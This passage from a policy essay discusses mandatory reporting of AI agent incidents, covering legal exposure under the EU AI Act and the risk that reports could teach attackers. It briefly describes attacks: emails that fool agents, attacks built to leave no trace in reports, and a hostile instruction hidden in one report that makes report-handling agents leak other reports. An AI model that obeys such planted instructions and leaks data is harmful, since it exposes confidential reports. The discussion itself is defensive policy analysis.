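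Legal exposure is the most serious objection, because it gives a company a reason to define its incidents narrowly. In its template for reports on general-purpose models, the Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is weaker than the protection American pilots get, because it doesn't rule out using the facts in a report to support a fine or a lawsuit. A full waiver would be hard to justify for a large company whose agent had harmed strangers, so individual employees and reports of near misses, which have no victim to compensate, are better candidates for protection.

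Finally, attackers could learn from reports. A description of an email that fooled one agent can help them fool another. Regulators can largely avoid this by keeping the technical details confidential until the developer has fixed the weakness, as security researchers already do. Pustozerova and colleagues raise problems that a delay doesn't solve. An attacker who knows what reports contain can design an attack that leaves no trace in them. A competitor could file invented reports and compare them with the published totals to work out what a rival had reported. And if agents help to write or read the reports, a hostile instruction hidden in one report could make the agents leak others. These are reasons to protect the reporting system like any other sensitive database, but they are weaker reasons against having one, since attackers can already study the agents themselves and most of the people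 who rely on those agents can't.
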